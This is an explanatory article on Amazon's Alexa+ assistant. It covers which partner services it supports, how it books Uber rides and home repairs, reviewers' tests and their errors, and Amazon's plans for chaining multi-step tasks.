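Amazon can announce a partner service a year or more before it works. In February 2025 Yoshitake named Grubhub among the companies "already using these tools". When Consumer Reports tested Alexa+ in late 2025, Grubhub was still marked as coming soon in the Alexa+ Store, the section of the Alexa app that lists partner services. Amazon did not begin to offer delivery orders through Grubhub and Uber Eats in conversation until 2026, starting with the newer Echo Show 8 and larger screens. The store had also listed Fandango as coming soon, and its cinema tickets were still only planned in July 2026.

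A few partner services worked during Early Access. Del Rey ordered an Uber by voice in July 2025 (*Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, 2025). Consumer Reports listed Uber, OpenTable, Thumbtack, Ticketmaster and the travel publisher Fodor's as supported, along with Amazon's own emergency service. Dataconomy listed the same five outside companies plus Suno.

On 23 December 2025 Amazon announced four more companies: Expedia for hotels, Yelp and Angi for home services, and Square for beauty and wellness appointments, according to PPC Land's *Alexa gains Expedia, Yelp, Angi and Square*. They would arrive the following year, according to PYMNTS's *Alexa+ Now Integrated With Square, Expedia and Yelp*, although its headline suggests that they were ready. The travel company eDreams ODIGEO followed in October 2026, with its service due "in the coming weeks", according to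 Wilmot (2026) in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*.

The table separates the date when Amazon or the partner named a service from the first evidence that customers could use it.

| Task | Company | Named | Evidence that it was live | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | Uber | February 2025 | Working in July 2025 | Del Rey |
| Restaurant reservations | OpenTable | February 2025 | Available by July 2025 | Del Rey |
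| Home repairs | Thumbtack | February 2025 | Available by late 2025 | Consumer Reports |
| Event tickets | Ticketmaster | February 2025 | Available by late 2025 | Consumer Reports |
| Travel planning | Fodor's | February 2025 | Available by late 2025 | Consumer Reports |
| Music generation | Suno | February 2025 | Available by about December 2025 | Dataconomy |
| Food delivery | Grubhub | February 2025 | Rollout began in 2026 | Amazon |
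| Food delivery | Uber Eats | By July 2026 | Rollout began in 2026 | Amazon |
| Appointments | Vagaro | By July 2026 | Available by July 2026 | Amazon |
| Hotels | Expedia | December 2025 | Planned for 2026 | PPC Land |
| Home services | Angi, Yelp | December 2025 (Yelp also in February) | Planned for 2026 | PPC Land |
| Beauty and wellness appointments | Square | December 2025 | Planned for 2026 | PPC Land |
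| Rides | Lyft | July 2026 | Due to start building later in 2026 | Amazon |
| Household jobs | Taskrabbit | July 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Amazon |
| Cinema tickets | Fandango | By late 2025 | Still planned in July 2026 | Amazon |
| Hotels | Priceline | July 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Amazon |
| Trains and coaches | Brightline, FlixBus, Greyhound | July 2026 | Due to start building later in 2026 | Amazon |
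| Flights, hotels, rail and car rental | eDreams ODIGEO | October 2026 | Due within weeks | Wilmot |

Some of the planned services may have launched since. Amazon's July 2026 announcements did not confirm that Expedia, Angi, Yelp or Square was live, though any of them could have launched without being mentioned. An undated AWS page lists Taskrabbit, Fandango, Priceline and Lyft, along with Uber and Grubhub, as brands that reach customers through Alexa+. But Amazon described the first four as plans in July, so the page is poor evidence that those four work.

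A partner's live integration may also do less than Amazon first suggested. Yoshitake wrote in 2025 that customers could buy Ticketmaster tickets through Alexa+ with a payment method saved in their Amazon account, but in its consumer post Amazon now promises only reminders.

Amazon's partner totals are a poor guide to how many errands Alexa+ can run. Panos Panay said in December 2025 that more than 150 partners helped with Alexa+'s integrations and that Amazon still had to bring in more (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*). Lists from Consumer Reports and Dataconomy, from around the same time, contain only five or six outside companies. Panay's total probably includes many partners that play music or connect devices.

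### When the right company isn't a partner

In July 2025, Del Rey asked Alexa+ to book a table at a new sushi restaurant near his home. The restaurant took reservations through Resy, but Alexa+'s only restaurant-booking partner was OpenTable, a Resy competitor. Alexa+ told him it couldn't make the reservation and gave him the restaurant's phone number.

OpenTable says it has more than 60,000 restaurants. That is enough for someone who wants Italian food nearby, but it didn't help Del Rey, who wanted a specific restaurant.

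This problem affects rides less. Most people going to the airport don't care which driver takes them, so Uber alone can satisfy many requests, at least where it operates. Repairs fall in between. A marketplace such as Thumbtack may have several suitable plumbers, but a customer who wants the one who fixed the boiler last year may not find them there.

Alexa+ could have used the Web Action SDK to book through Resy's website only if Resy had become a partner, because Amazon designed the SDK for companies that had agreed to take part and had defined the steps on their own sites. Software that can use a browser could in principle fill in Resy's booking form without a partnership. Of the two approaches Amazon described, only the more ambitious one in its consumer post, in which Alexa+ finds its own way around the web, would work that way.

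MCP may bring in more companies, because those that already have an MCP server have less work to do. They still need Amazon's approval, and those outside the main categories start at a disadvantage because customers have to remember their names. Alexa+ doesn't need an outside partner for tasks that involve Amazon's own services, such as ordering groceries from Amazon Fresh.

None of these connections can book a table at a restaurant that takes reservations only by phone. Google's Duplex, which Engadget brought up after Alexa+ was unveiled in 2025, has been able since 2018 to phone a restaurant and ask for a table in a human-sounding voice.

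## Ordering an Uber ride

Long before Alexa+, people could order an Uber through an Echo using Uber's skill for the old Alexa, which they set up by entering the Echo's location. They could choose a type of car, which Uber would send to their default pickup point, but they couldn't give a destination, according to Gotta Be Mobile's *19 Cool Things Your Echo and Alexa Can Do*. Lyft's skill accepted only two destinations, home and work, which customers had to save beforehand.

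With Alexa+, customers can name any destination, compare fares and change their minds along the way. The assistant can also get more wrong, because it has to work out both a pickup and a drop-off address for every ride. The old Uber skill used one address, which the customer had entered once and could check.

### From the request to the car

Amazon describes the process on a help page. The table shows which parts depend on the customer.

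| Step | What the customer does | What Alexa+ or Uber does |
|---|---|---|
| Linking (once) | Grants permissions and connects an Uber account | Alexa+ guides the customer through it |
| Destination | Names it | Alexa+ asks for missing details |
| Options | Chooses a car | Alexa+ presents waiting times and fares |
| Correction | Notices a mistake and says what is wrong | Alexa+ changes the request |
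| Confirmation | Approves the ride | Alexa+ sends the booking to Uber |
| Payment | Nothing | Uber charges the default card on the account |
| Pickup | Finds the car | Both companies' apps show notifications |
| Cancellation | Asks for it and agrees to any fee | Alexa+ states the fee, then cancels |

Customers can ask for a larger car without knowing what Uber calls it. For example, Amazon suggests asking for a car with room for six people and luggage, and Alexa+ has to match that request to a type of ride. Amazon presents correcting the drop-off address as another way to adjust a request, so it probably works only before the ride is booked. Someone who notices a wrong address when the car is on its way may have to cancel or use Uber's app.

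The user appears to confirm the ride, which is the most important step, although Amazon's wording is unclear. Amazon writes that Alexa "confirms your ride request", which could mean that Alexa+ only announces what it has booked. But the next sentence begins "Once you confirm your ride", and the technology reviewer David Pogue, who ordered a ride for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* in summer 2026, describes confirming the trip himself.

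Uber then emails a confirmation to the address on the customer's Amazon account, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. If a couple shares an account, one partner may therefore get the email about the other's ride.

### What linking allows

Linking an Uber account gives Alexa+ ongoing permission to use it, while each confirmation approves a single ride. According to Amazon's *Connect Your Third-Party Services to Alexa+*, customers can link an account when they first ask for a car or beforehand in the Alexa app, where they can also unlink it. The analyst Carolina Milanesi found setting up Uber "straightforward" in *Alexa+ Early Access* (2025), though she doesn't report taking a ride. A TechCrunch reviewer, in a 2025 article republished by BusinessGhana, found it a bit tedious to have to grant permissions to Uber and other services one by one, but liked seeing what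 each service requested before she agreed.

Uber probably connects to Alexa+ much as home-service companies do. Amazon describes linking those companies through OAuth, a standard way to give one company limited access to a customer's account with another. The customer signs in with the second company and approves the access. That company issues a digital token, so the first never needs the password.

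Linking also lets the companies share information. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), Amazon may share the content of a customer's requests with a partner, including text transcripts. A transcript might include the customer's reason for the trip as well as the pickup location Uber needs.

Each person with an Alexa profile can link their own ride account, and Alexa can recognise people by voice if they have set up a voice ID. Amazon doesn't explain on its ride pages whose account is charged when a guest asks for a car.

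Anyone in a kitchen can use the Echo there. In *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*, a July 2025 review for The Verge, Tuohy describes trying out a ticket purchase through her linked Ticketmaster account. Later that day, she received a notice in the Alexa app that anyone with access to her Alexa devices could order tickets. She called this alarming and wanted the option of a PIN. A linked Uber account seems to raise the same problem, whereas a screen lock usually protects the Uber app on a phone.

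### Who pays, and what the customer approves

Uber charges the default card on the customer's Uber account, even if they have a different card saved with Amazon. Someone whose default card belongs to their employer would need to change it in Uber's app before asking Alexa+ for a personal ride.

The choice of card also affects which safeguards apply. Amazon lets customers turn off voice purchasing or require a spoken code for it, but warns in its terms that these settings "may not apply" to purchases it doesn't process, such as when a customer gives a credit card directly to another company. An Uber ride seems to fit that description, so parents can't count on a code to stop their children from ordering one. Amazon blocks voice purchasing in Alexa+ Kids, its mode for children's profiles, but doesn't specify whether this covers rides.

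Payment through Amazon may become more common. In July 2026 Amazon named five companies that planned to let customers pay with Amazon Wallet that year. They included Fandango and Taskrabbit, but not Uber or Lyft.

Amazon explains the steps before payment most clearly in its instructions for home-service companies. Alexa+ calls the company's booking function twice, first to request an estimate. The company returns the charges, the cancellation policy and the customer's available payment methods. Alexa+ presents the charges and the policy to the customer, who picks a payment method and confirms. Alexa+ makes the second call, which places the booking, only after this confirmation. Both calls carry the same booking number, so the company can match the approval to the estimate.

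For ride companies that connect through MCP, Amazon provides a checkout card on Echo devices with screens. It shows the route, the pickup and drop-off addresses, the type of car, the fare and the last four digits of the payment card. Uber's connection is older, so its customers may see something different.

### Responsibility for a mistaken ride

Amazon warns in its terms, last updated on 14 May 2026, that Alexa may take "an action different from what you requested". It doesn't guarantee that Alexa is accurate or reliable. It also disclaims responsibility for purchases it doesn't process, and for partners' services generally. Unless the law requires otherwise, Amazon limits its total liability for any claim about the use of Alexa to $50. A missed flight usually costs more than that, and a long ride to an airport can too.

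The terms do not specifically mention a car sent to the wrong address. Amazon does not promise a refund or say who should pay when Alexa+ caused the error and neither the customer nor Uber made a mistake. It tells customers with questions about a purchase to contact the company that provided the service.

So the customer would have to take the problem to Uber, whose terms also apply to the ride. That would be awkward because, as far as Uber can tell, the customer ordered and approved the trip, and the evidence that Alexa+ misunderstood is in a conversation with Amazon's assistant.

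### Three attempts at a ride

Jason Del Rey's test came first, in July 2025, on an eight-inch Echo Show, which has a screen. He wrote that ordering an Uber by voice "worked seamlessly" once he had given Alexa+ access to his account.

In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, a reviewer who got access in October 2025 had no trouble booking a table at an Italian restaurant, but when he tried to order an Uber, Alexa+ got both his home address and the destination wrong. He wondered whether he had entered his home address incorrectly, so he asked Alexa+ what it was, and it gave the right one. *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade* doesn't report how he phrased the Uber request or which addresses Alexa+ proposed.

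Pogue's test, in summer 2026, seems to be the only published one from after the US launch. He asked for an Uber to Grand Central Terminal, chose a car and confirmed. He called ordering this way "amazing", which carries some weight because he was otherwise scathing about Alexa+, which failed about half of the tasks he gave it. But Grand Central is an easy destination, because its name is famous and unlikely to be confused with another branch. A friend's house or a chain pharmacy would have been harder.

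Three attempts, two of them successful, are too few to estimate reliably how often Alexa+ gets rides right. Even if they were a random sample from an unchanging product, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 9% to 99%, and Amazon kept changing Alexa+ during the year or so over which the tests were spread. The two successes cover only ordering the ride, since neither reviewer describes the journey. Pogue and Del Rey used Echos with screens, as the Consumer Reports reviewer mostly did, so there is no clear result for a speaker without a screen, where the customer has to check everything by ear.

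### How both addresses could be wrong

Consumer Reports doesn't explain the failure. Alexa+ evidently recognized that the reviewer wanted a ride and proposed two addresses, so it probably routed the request correctly. The mistake seems to have been in filling in the parameters, here the pickup and drop-off addresses.

The wrong home address is the more surprising error. An Echo stays in one place, so the pickup point should be the easiest part of the request. Alexa+ also had the correct address stored, since it could recite it when the reviewer asked. But each prompt contains only some of what Alexa+ has stored. The address may have been in the prompt for that question and missing when he asked for a car, in which case the model could have made one up.

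More mundane explanations are also possible. Alexa+ may have taken the pickup point from another record, such as an old delivery address or a "home" saved in the Uber account years earlier. Or it may have passed on the right address, which a place search then matched to the wrong street.

Both addresses were wrong, which suggests a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each address is wrong in 5% of rides. If the errors were independent, both would occur in one ride in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). A single mistake about the reviewer's location is more plausible. If Alexa+ placed him in a town where he used to live, it would get the pickup point wrong and might then look for "the pharmacy" in that town too. This explanation is weaker if he gave a full street address as his destination.

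Under any of these explanations, asking Alexa+ for a home address is a poor way for customers to check that it will send a car there. They need to check the addresses in the ride request itself.

### What confirmation can catch

A customer who sees or hears both addresses before agreeing to the ride can catch the error Consumer Reports described, and can also catch a car that is too small or a fare that is too high. Mistaken rides should therefore be less common than mistakes in the conversation.

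This protection depends on what Alexa+ presents. For the MCP connections, Amazon tells ride companies that Alexa may skip the checkout card if any required item is missing, including a picture of the payment card's logo. In principle, a broken link to a logo could keep both written addresses off the screen and leave the customer with only the spoken reply.

It also depends on the customer's attention. Tuohy asked Alexa+ to book a dinner for a Friday two weeks away. It offered "Friday, July 31st", and she agreed. She discovered that 31 July 2025 was a Thursday when OpenTable texted her the confirmation. She missed the error even though she is an experienced reviewer and was testing the product. A wrong house number, or a street name that exists in two neighbouring towns, would be harder to notice.

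Alexa+ may also mistake someone else's words for an answer. By default, it keeps listening for a few seconds after it replies. *Alexa+, the Liar*, a Notebookcheck review published in June 2026, reports that Alexa+ deleted a kitchen timer after the reviewer set it and went on talking to his parents, apparently because it took part of their conversation as a command. Stray talk seems unlikely to order a ride from scratch, since that takes a destination, a choice of car and an approval. But at the end of a real order, a "yes" meant for someone else in the room might be enough to approve it.

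### Whether voice beats the phone

Del Rey wondered how often people would order a ride this way when they could pull out their phones. None of the three reviewers timed an Uber order against the app. The nearest comparison is Tuohy's restaurant booking, which she estimated was slower and less accurate than using OpenTable's app would have been.

The phone has a further advantage for rides because Uber's app can use its location to suggest a pickup point, and shows the address on a map, where a mistake of several miles is obvious. Most people will also take the phone with them, and they may need it to find the right car at the kerb and to order the return ride, since the Echo stays at home.

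Amazon argues that people order rides when they are rushing out the door, and that Alexa+ lets them do it without reaching for the phone. Panos Panay, Amazon's devices chief, adds that picking up a phone exposes people to distractions. He was talking to Del Rey about settling family debates when he made that point. When he spoke to Fortune in December 2025, he described getting an Uber as a further step for the same assistant.

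The hands-free argument is stronger than the one about distraction. A parent who is dressing a toddler can call a car without stopping. Tuohy, despite her failed tests, valued being able to run errands while cooking or folding laundry. Voice could also help people who have difficulty with touchscreens. But much of this benefit is lost if the parent has to look up from the toddler to check two addresses. Alexa+ is most convenient for familiar trips with unmistakable destinations, which are also the trips it is least likely to get wrong.

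### The wait for Lyft

Uber may not remain the only choice. Lyft was due to start building its connection later in 2026, but there was no sign by early December that customers could use it through Alexa+. Lyft previously had a skill for the old Alexa, which its marketing team hoped would help persuade people to try Lyft for the first time, according to Amazon.

A second ride service would let customers compare prices, but Alexa+ would also have to ask which one to use. Amazon plans to show a choice of logos when a customer has linked more than one service and doesn't name one. A similar choice caused trouble when Pogue ordered Thai food. Alexa+ asked whether he wanted Grubhub or Uber Eats. He said Grubhub, and it asked again. He repeated his answer several times, but Alexa+ kept telling him that the restaurant was available on both.

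## Booking a repair service

On stage in February 2025, Daniel Rausch asked Alexa+ to get his oven fixed and told it when he was free. Engadget reported that it then went to Thumbtack's website to hire a professional, so Rausch didn't have to click through the menus himself.

In Amazon's demo, the audience saw Alexa+ use one partner's website. Engadget's reporter, who hadn't yet tried the assistant, noted that everything so far had been in "highly controlled demos". The report gives no indication that a repairer accepted the job or came to the house.

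Amazon only promised the rest, including that there would be "no need to supervise or intervene". Rausch told Engadget that people just want the plumber booked, without fussing with websites and phone calls. That is a fair standard for the feature, and Alexa+ has done only part of the job if the customer still has to phone the plumber.

### Why a repair is harder than a ride

Customers booking a repair have to describe a fault they may not understand, whereas a ride requires only a destination. An oven that won't heat could have a broken element, a bad thermostat or a problem in the kitchen's wiring, and the wiring is a job for an electrician. If Alexa+ contacts the wrong kind of tradesperson, the customer may not find out until the visit.

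The price is also uncertain. Uber shows a fare before the customer agrees to the ride, but a repairer often can't name a price before looking at the oven. Amazon's technical instructions for home-service companies therefore allow several kinds of estimate, including a minimum charge, an hourly rate, a flat fee and a range. These are hard to compare. For example, a repairer who charges $60 an hour is cheaper than one who charges a flat $150 only if the job takes less than two and a half hours, and nobody knows how long it will take at the time of booking. Customers can ask Alexa+ for the cheapest option, but its answer may be based on a guess.

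The repairer also has to accept the job. A customer may choose an electrician for her good reviews, then find that she is busy or doesn't take small jobs.

Repairs are simpler than rides in one respect, because there is only one address to get right and it is usually the customer's home.

### What the customer does now

Amazon's *About Home Services with Alexa+* lists house cleaning, lawn care, appliance and electrical repairs, junk removal and TV mounting among its examples of jobs. When a customer describes a problem, Alexa+ first sends a short summary and a ZIP code to the partner, which returns the services that might fit.

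Amazon lets the partner match the job to a service itself, by returning a single service with a high confidence score. The partner can instead return its whole list with every score set to zero, and Alexa+ then picks the service whose description fits best. If the partner returns nothing, Alexa+ treats the job as one the partner doesn't support.

Alexa+ then asks questions in conversation, taking them from a form that the partner supplies for each service. Some questions have a fixed set of answers, such as standard, deep or move-out cleaning. Alexa+ asks others only after a particular answer to an earlier question.

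Amazon's *Home Services*, a test script for developers last updated in July 2026, contains a sample conversation about house cleaning. The customer says that the house has three bedrooms and needs a deep clean, then chooses from a list of cleaners that Alexa+ shows. Alexa+ then asks how many bedrooms there are because the form includes that question, so the customer has to repeat the answer.

Customers can compare professionals by ratings, reviews, prices and response times, and can ask Alexa+ to sort or filter the list. The response times and ratings could mislead them. Amazon suggests asking for someone "who can respond to my request in an hour", but the response time is how long a professional typically takes to reply, not to arrive. Amazon also tells partners to give professionals without any reviews a rating of zero. Unless Alexa+ corrects for this when it sorts by rating, a professional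 with no reviews would rank below one with only bad reviews.

Finally, Alexa+ summarises the request and asks for approval. In the sample conversation, the customer says yes and Alexa+ replies, "Great! Your request has been sent." It passes on the customer's name, phone number, email address and home address so the professional can get in touch.

Customers may first have to link an account with the marketplace, much as they do for Uber. Amazon lets partners skip this step by using contact details that Alexa+ shares, with the customer's consent, to find an existing account or create a new one. Customers then don't have to scan a QR code and sign in on a phone, but some may end up with an account at a company they have never dealt with directly.

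### A request or an appointment

Amazon describes two ways for a home-services conversation to end, with an appointment or with only a request for service. Most partners use the second, and the message "Your request has been sent" does not confirm an appointment.

In that version, which Amazon calls messaging, Alexa+ sends the job details to the professional the customer chose. The professional then contacts the customer to schedule the work. The message may lead to a quote, but it commits neither side to a price or a time.

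When the message goes through, the partner's server returns only a success code. Amazon tells developers that there is no booking for Alexa to track afterwards. So Alexa+ has no way to find out through this connection whether the electrician has agreed to come on Tuesday or never replied. It therefore can't "come back to tell you it's done", as Amazon promised it would for the oven.

In the other version, which is closer to the promise, the marketplace picks the professional and the customer picks a date and time. Alexa+ places the booking once the customer has approved an estimate, and it can check the status later. Even in this version, a booking can exist before the marketplace has assigned a professional.

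Customers mostly seem to get the first version. Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* says that Alexa+ can't change or cancel home-service appointments, so customers have to contact the provider themselves. Amazon's specification for full bookings, by contrast, includes functions for changing and cancelling appointments.

Alexa+ does more to book a haircut than a repair. It can find open time slots and book one, according to Amazon's *About Local Booking with Alexa+*, and customers can also ask it to cancel, according to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*. A salon knows roughly how long a haircut takes and what it costs, so it can publish its free slots and let software book them. An electrician has more reason to talk to the customer first, because the job might take twenty minutes or a whole day.

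Amazon's wording for home services makes it easy to mistake a requested appointment for a confirmed one. Amazon tells customers that Alexa+ will walk them through "requesting your appointment" and that they will receive a confirmation email. Until a professional has agreed to a time, it would be safer to treat that email as a receipt for the request.

Mistakes do less harm when Alexa+ only requests a service. If it describes the fault badly, the electrician can ask about it by phone before anyone travels or pays. With a ride, only the customer checks the details before the car sets off.

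### Thumbtack, Angi and Yelp

Amazon doesn't specify which version Thumbtack uses, but the evidence suggests it is a request. Thumbtack's chief executive says the integration will "connect" homeowners with professionals. On a page for customers referred by Armis, their claims handler, Thumbtack says they choose a professional, give a preferred date and complete a form "to book your pro". The professional then contacts them to arrange the final details, so Thumbtack evidently counts a job as booked before everything is arranged.

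Thumbtack also lets customers book a set time for some jobs. Its *Introducing the One App for Your Home* describes a customer who wants lawn care, clicks on a professional and picks a free time from a calendar. There is no sign that Alexa+ customers can use these calendars. If they could, Alexa+ might book a lawn service almost as completely as a haircut, although an unexplained electrical fault would still need a conversation.

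Angi, a rival marketplace, has moved away from matching homeowners with professionals automatically. According to Angi's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), its plan for 2025 was to create a match only when a homeowner chooses a specific professional. That fits Amazon's messaging version and seems to rule out the one in which the marketplace chooses. Direct booking was still a future goal in Angi's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which said the company's new platform should "ultimately" make it possible. Chain Store Age's coverage of the planned Angi and Yelp integrations likewise reported that customers would use Alexa+ to request quotes for home services.

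Both were due in 2026. Angi's August letter mentions "our Amazon Alexa integration" alongside its ChatGPT app, which could suggest that customers already had the integration. But when Angi announced an app for Google's Gemini that month, it still described Alexa+ as "upcoming". According to MediaPost's *Expedia, Yelp, Angi, Square Build Agentic Experiences For Alexa+*, Alexa+ is supposed to show recommendations from all the marketplaces once there are several, but it was unclear whether it would compare them.

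Angi is also piloting an "AI Front Desk" that follows up on service requests by phoning homeowners on behalf of small businesses to agree on a time. By August it had booked only dozens of appointments. If Angi extended it to requests from Alexa+, one AI would record the problem and another would call the customer to schedule the visit.

### An electrician in July 2025

The most complete published test of a repair request took place during Early Access, when Tuohy of The Verge asked Alexa+ for an electrician. Her sprinkler pump and internet router shared a circuit, which tripped whenever the pump started and cut off her Wi-Fi. She had put off the repair for two years.

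Alexa+ found several highly rated electricians through Thumbtack and highlighted three. Tuohy chose one and asked for a visit in a week. Alexa+ then asked about her house and the fault. She compared this exchange to filling in a web form by voice. Alexa+ then said it was sending the request through Thumbtack's website and that she would get updates soon.

A few hours later she had heard nothing more from Alexa+. She had received an email from Thumbtack, "the first of many", and a text from the electrician asking her to call or text to schedule an appointment.

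Tuohy counted this as a failure, and by Rausch's standard it was one, since she still had to contact the electrician. But Alexa+ had matched an unusual problem to the right trade and got her request to a person within hours. It failed at scheduling, because she had asked for a visit on a particular day and got only an introduction. The same test would have been a success if Amazon had promised only an introduction.

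### A plumber in summer 2026

Pogue got less far a year later. He started with one of Amazon's suggested tasks, finding a home maintenance professional, and asked for a septic-system repair. Alexa+ said it didn't support that service and offered plumbing instead.

Alexa+ failed at the matching step. It had recognised that he wanted a repair, so it had probably routed the request correctly. Either the marketplace offered no septic service through Alexa+ or the search missed it. Alexa+ did at least tell him about the gap, which is better than sending the job to someone who couldn't do it.

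Pogue accepted the plumber and tried an extreme case, telling Alexa+ that untreated sewage was pouring out of his kitchen faucet. Alexa+ asked whether this was urgent. It failed to infer the answer from what he had already said, much like the repeated question about bedrooms in Amazon's sample conversation. This was more irritating than harmful, because a needless question takes only a few seconds to answer, while a wrong guess about urgency could leave someone waiting for days.

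Alexa+ then asked when Pogue needed the work done, and the screen showed four answers: "ASAP", "Within a week", "Further out" and "I haven't decided yet". When he said "ASAP", Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq."

Pogue guesses that Alexa+ heard "Hey Shaq", which would make this a speech-recognition error. But Alexa+ also failed to use the context. It had just asked a question with four suggested answers, one of which sounded a lot like what it had heard. It could have tried to match his reply to those answers before treating it as a joke. Pogue argues that it should have listened only for those four, but that would be too strict, because a customer might want to say "Thursday" or "cancel".

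Pogue's account of the plumber ends there, so it provides no evidence about the later steps. He was probably on his way to sending a request, as Tuohy did, rather than booking an appointment, because "further out" is not an appointment time and Amazon's full booking process requires the customer to pick a date and an hour.

There seems to be no published test from after the US launch in which anyone reached a repairer. During Early Access, a GeekWire writer still found it easier to schedule a home repair without Alexa+, which is one user's opinion but is consistent with the two tests.

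### The promise and the present process

The table compares the oven promise with what Tuohy experienced and with the messaging process that Amazon described in July 2026.

| Step | Promise, February 2025 | Tuohy's test, July 2025 | Messaging process, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a professional | Alexa+ finds one | Tuohy chose from a list | The customer chooses from a list |
| Sending the job | Alexa+ logs in and works through the web | Through Thumbtack's website, according to Alexa+ | Through the partner's API |
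| Agreeing on a time | Alexa+ arranges the repair | The electrician asked Tuohy to get in touch | The professional contacts the customer |
| Reporting back | Alexa+ announces that it has arranged the repair | No word after a few hours | Alexa+ announces that it has sent the request |

Tuohy's test fits Amazon's 2025 statement that Alexa+ was using Nova Act, Amazon's browser-operating model, for Thumbtack. It is less clear whether Alexa+ still does this. Home services now connect through APIs, but Amazon has kept an optional field in its booking function for "WebAction implementations". Partners can use it to report progress with values such as "hang tight" and "almost done", which would suit software slowly clicking through a website. The field may serve a live integration or be left over from an old one. In either case, it covers only partners' sites.

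The remaining gap has more to do with arranging the job than with browsing. Even if Alexa+ filled in Thumbtack's form perfectly, it would still have to wait for an electrician to answer, then agree with her on a time and perhaps a price. To do that unsupervised, it would need the customer's calendar, a spending limit and permission to negotiate. Amazon's current process doesn't include this negotiation, and even in the fullest version, the customer approves the estimate before Alexa+ books anything.

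## Handling several requests at once

Amazon promises that Alexa+ can handle several requests together, which can mean three different things. Customers can make one request after another in a single conversation and rely on Alexa+ to remember the subject. They can put several simple commands into one sentence, such as turning on the lights and opening the blinds. Or they can ask for linked actions, where Alexa+ needs the result of one to carry out the next, such as booking a table and texting the time to a friend.

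Reviewers have seen Alexa+ handle conversations and strings of household commands, with some lapses. No published test seems to show it completing linked actions across different services.

### Several requests in one conversation

Because Alexa+ keeps track of the conversation, customers can refer to something mentioned earlier without naming it again. In July 2025 Del Rey used Alexa+ to browse soccer tickets at a nearby stadium and narrow them down to the cheapest. This worked "quite well", but it took four minutes of talking, and he wasn't sure it was any better than searching on his phone.

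Alexa+ can keep track of a conversation's subject and still get the task wrong. In summer 2026 Pogue asked for a video about Presta valves, which are common on bicycle tyres, and got three videos about the Iran war. He complained that they had nothing to do with bikes, without mentioning valves again. Alexa+ offered to look for "bike-specific Presta valve tutorials", but the next results included two videos about Donald Trump.

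At other times, Alexa+ loses track, as it did when Pogue ordered Thai food. Several times, Del Rey had to say "Alexa" again mid-conversation because the assistant had stopped listening when he paused.

Amazon says in the July 2026 version of its unveiling post that a customer can also start a conversation on an Echo, continue it on a phone or in the car, and finish it on a computer. Alexa+ has more trouble remembering things for weeks. The Consumer Reports reviewer uploaded a photo of his mother's apple pie recipe, and Alexa+ could recite the exact ingredients. Two weeks later, it did not recognize what he was referring to and found the recipe only after extra prompting.

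The safest way to handle several errands is to make separate requests in one conversation, because the customer learns how each one turned out before making the next. For example, someone who has just booked a car can check the arrival time before asking Alexa+ to pass it on. This takes one more sentence than a linked request, but the customer is more likely to notice if something goes wrong.

### Several commands in one sentence

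Consumer Reports' reviewer found that customers can ask Alexa+ to control the kitchen lights, thermostat and blinds in a single request. With the old Alexa, they had to say "Alexa" and make a separate request for each. He called the change "a small victory over the old Alexa", but doesn't report how many times he tried it or how often it worked.

These commands don't depend on each other, so Alexa+ can send them at the same time, but only to devices it recognises. For the first few weeks, it didn't recognise the reviewer's motorised kitchen curtain, although he had added it to the app. If he had included the curtain in a longer command, Alexa+ could have carried out only the rest.

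AjTrek1 (2025) gave a less favourable account on the forum of the speaker maker Sonos in May 2025, early in the trial period. Alexa+ accepted "Turn on TV, kitchen and bedroom" for a home theatre and two smart lights, but the user had to speak deliberately and not too fast. Alexa+ could also play a radio station on a chosen speaker, but only as a separate request. Putting the music at the beginning or end of the combined request did not work.

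Amazon now says customers can use only their voice to create a Routine that combines lights, music and the weather forecast. That doesn't prove that the same combination works as a one-off request, because Alexa+ has time to set up a Routine before it runs.

As an example of a spoken Routine, Panos Panay told Del Rey he would ask Alexa to start dimming the lights every night at 8:30 "and then lock the doors". Panay counted four commands in this request, which has only two actions, so he presumably included the time and the nightly repetition, which are separate settings in an app. He said that setting this up in the Alexa app used to take at least a dozen and a half steps. Del Rey doesn't report trying the spoken version.

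Even a short command can contain two actions. On his site Spyglass, M.G. Siegler quotes a reviewer who used to tell Alexa to turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes, which means turning it on now and off later. Alexa+ sometimes said it had to create a Routine for this and then didn't run it. At other times it said "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off. The reviewer tried about a dozen times without getting a consistent response. Siegler had read that Alexa can handle multiple tasks at once, and he questioned whether it can.

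### Linked actions across services

Linked actions are harder because Alexa+ has to carry information from one service to another. In February 2025 Amazon said that its language models could "string together multiple such calls in a row", meaning API calls. In its example, Alexa+ makes a lunch reservation and then texts it to a friend.

After the reservation service accepted the booking, Alexa+ would still have to work out which contact the customer meant, write a message with the right restaurant and time, and send it. It couldn't save time by booking the table and sending the message at the same time, as it can when it controls lights and blinds.

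Amazon showed something similar at the unveiling. TechYes' *Amazon alexa ai upgrade artificial intelligence smart assistant* includes a photograph from the event captioned "Texting someone about an Uber with Alexa Plus," though it is unclear from the caption whether the presenter asked for the ride and the text together. Amazon was still promoting this kind of task in summer 2026. Its list of "50+ things to try with Alexa+", which Pogue worked through, suggested sending Alexa+ a picture of a concert poster and texting the friend you want to go with.

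### Moonraker

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal planning documents for Moonraker, an unreleased Amazon project to let Alexa complete several linked actions from a single request. The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* gives the example "book me a ride and text my friend". Bonggolto (2026), in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks*, says Moonraker differs from Alexa+ by performing related actions in sequence "rather than stopping after one task".

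Moonraker was the "highest cost" new initiative for Alexa+, according to one document from earlier in 2026. The document projected spending of more than $100 million that year alone on GPUs, the chips that run large AI models. It suggested delaying the project or scaling it back to cut costs. Amazon had lined up hundreds of Nvidia GPUs, and engineers had tested Moonraker with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models for advanced reasoning and visual responses. Amazon declined to comment.

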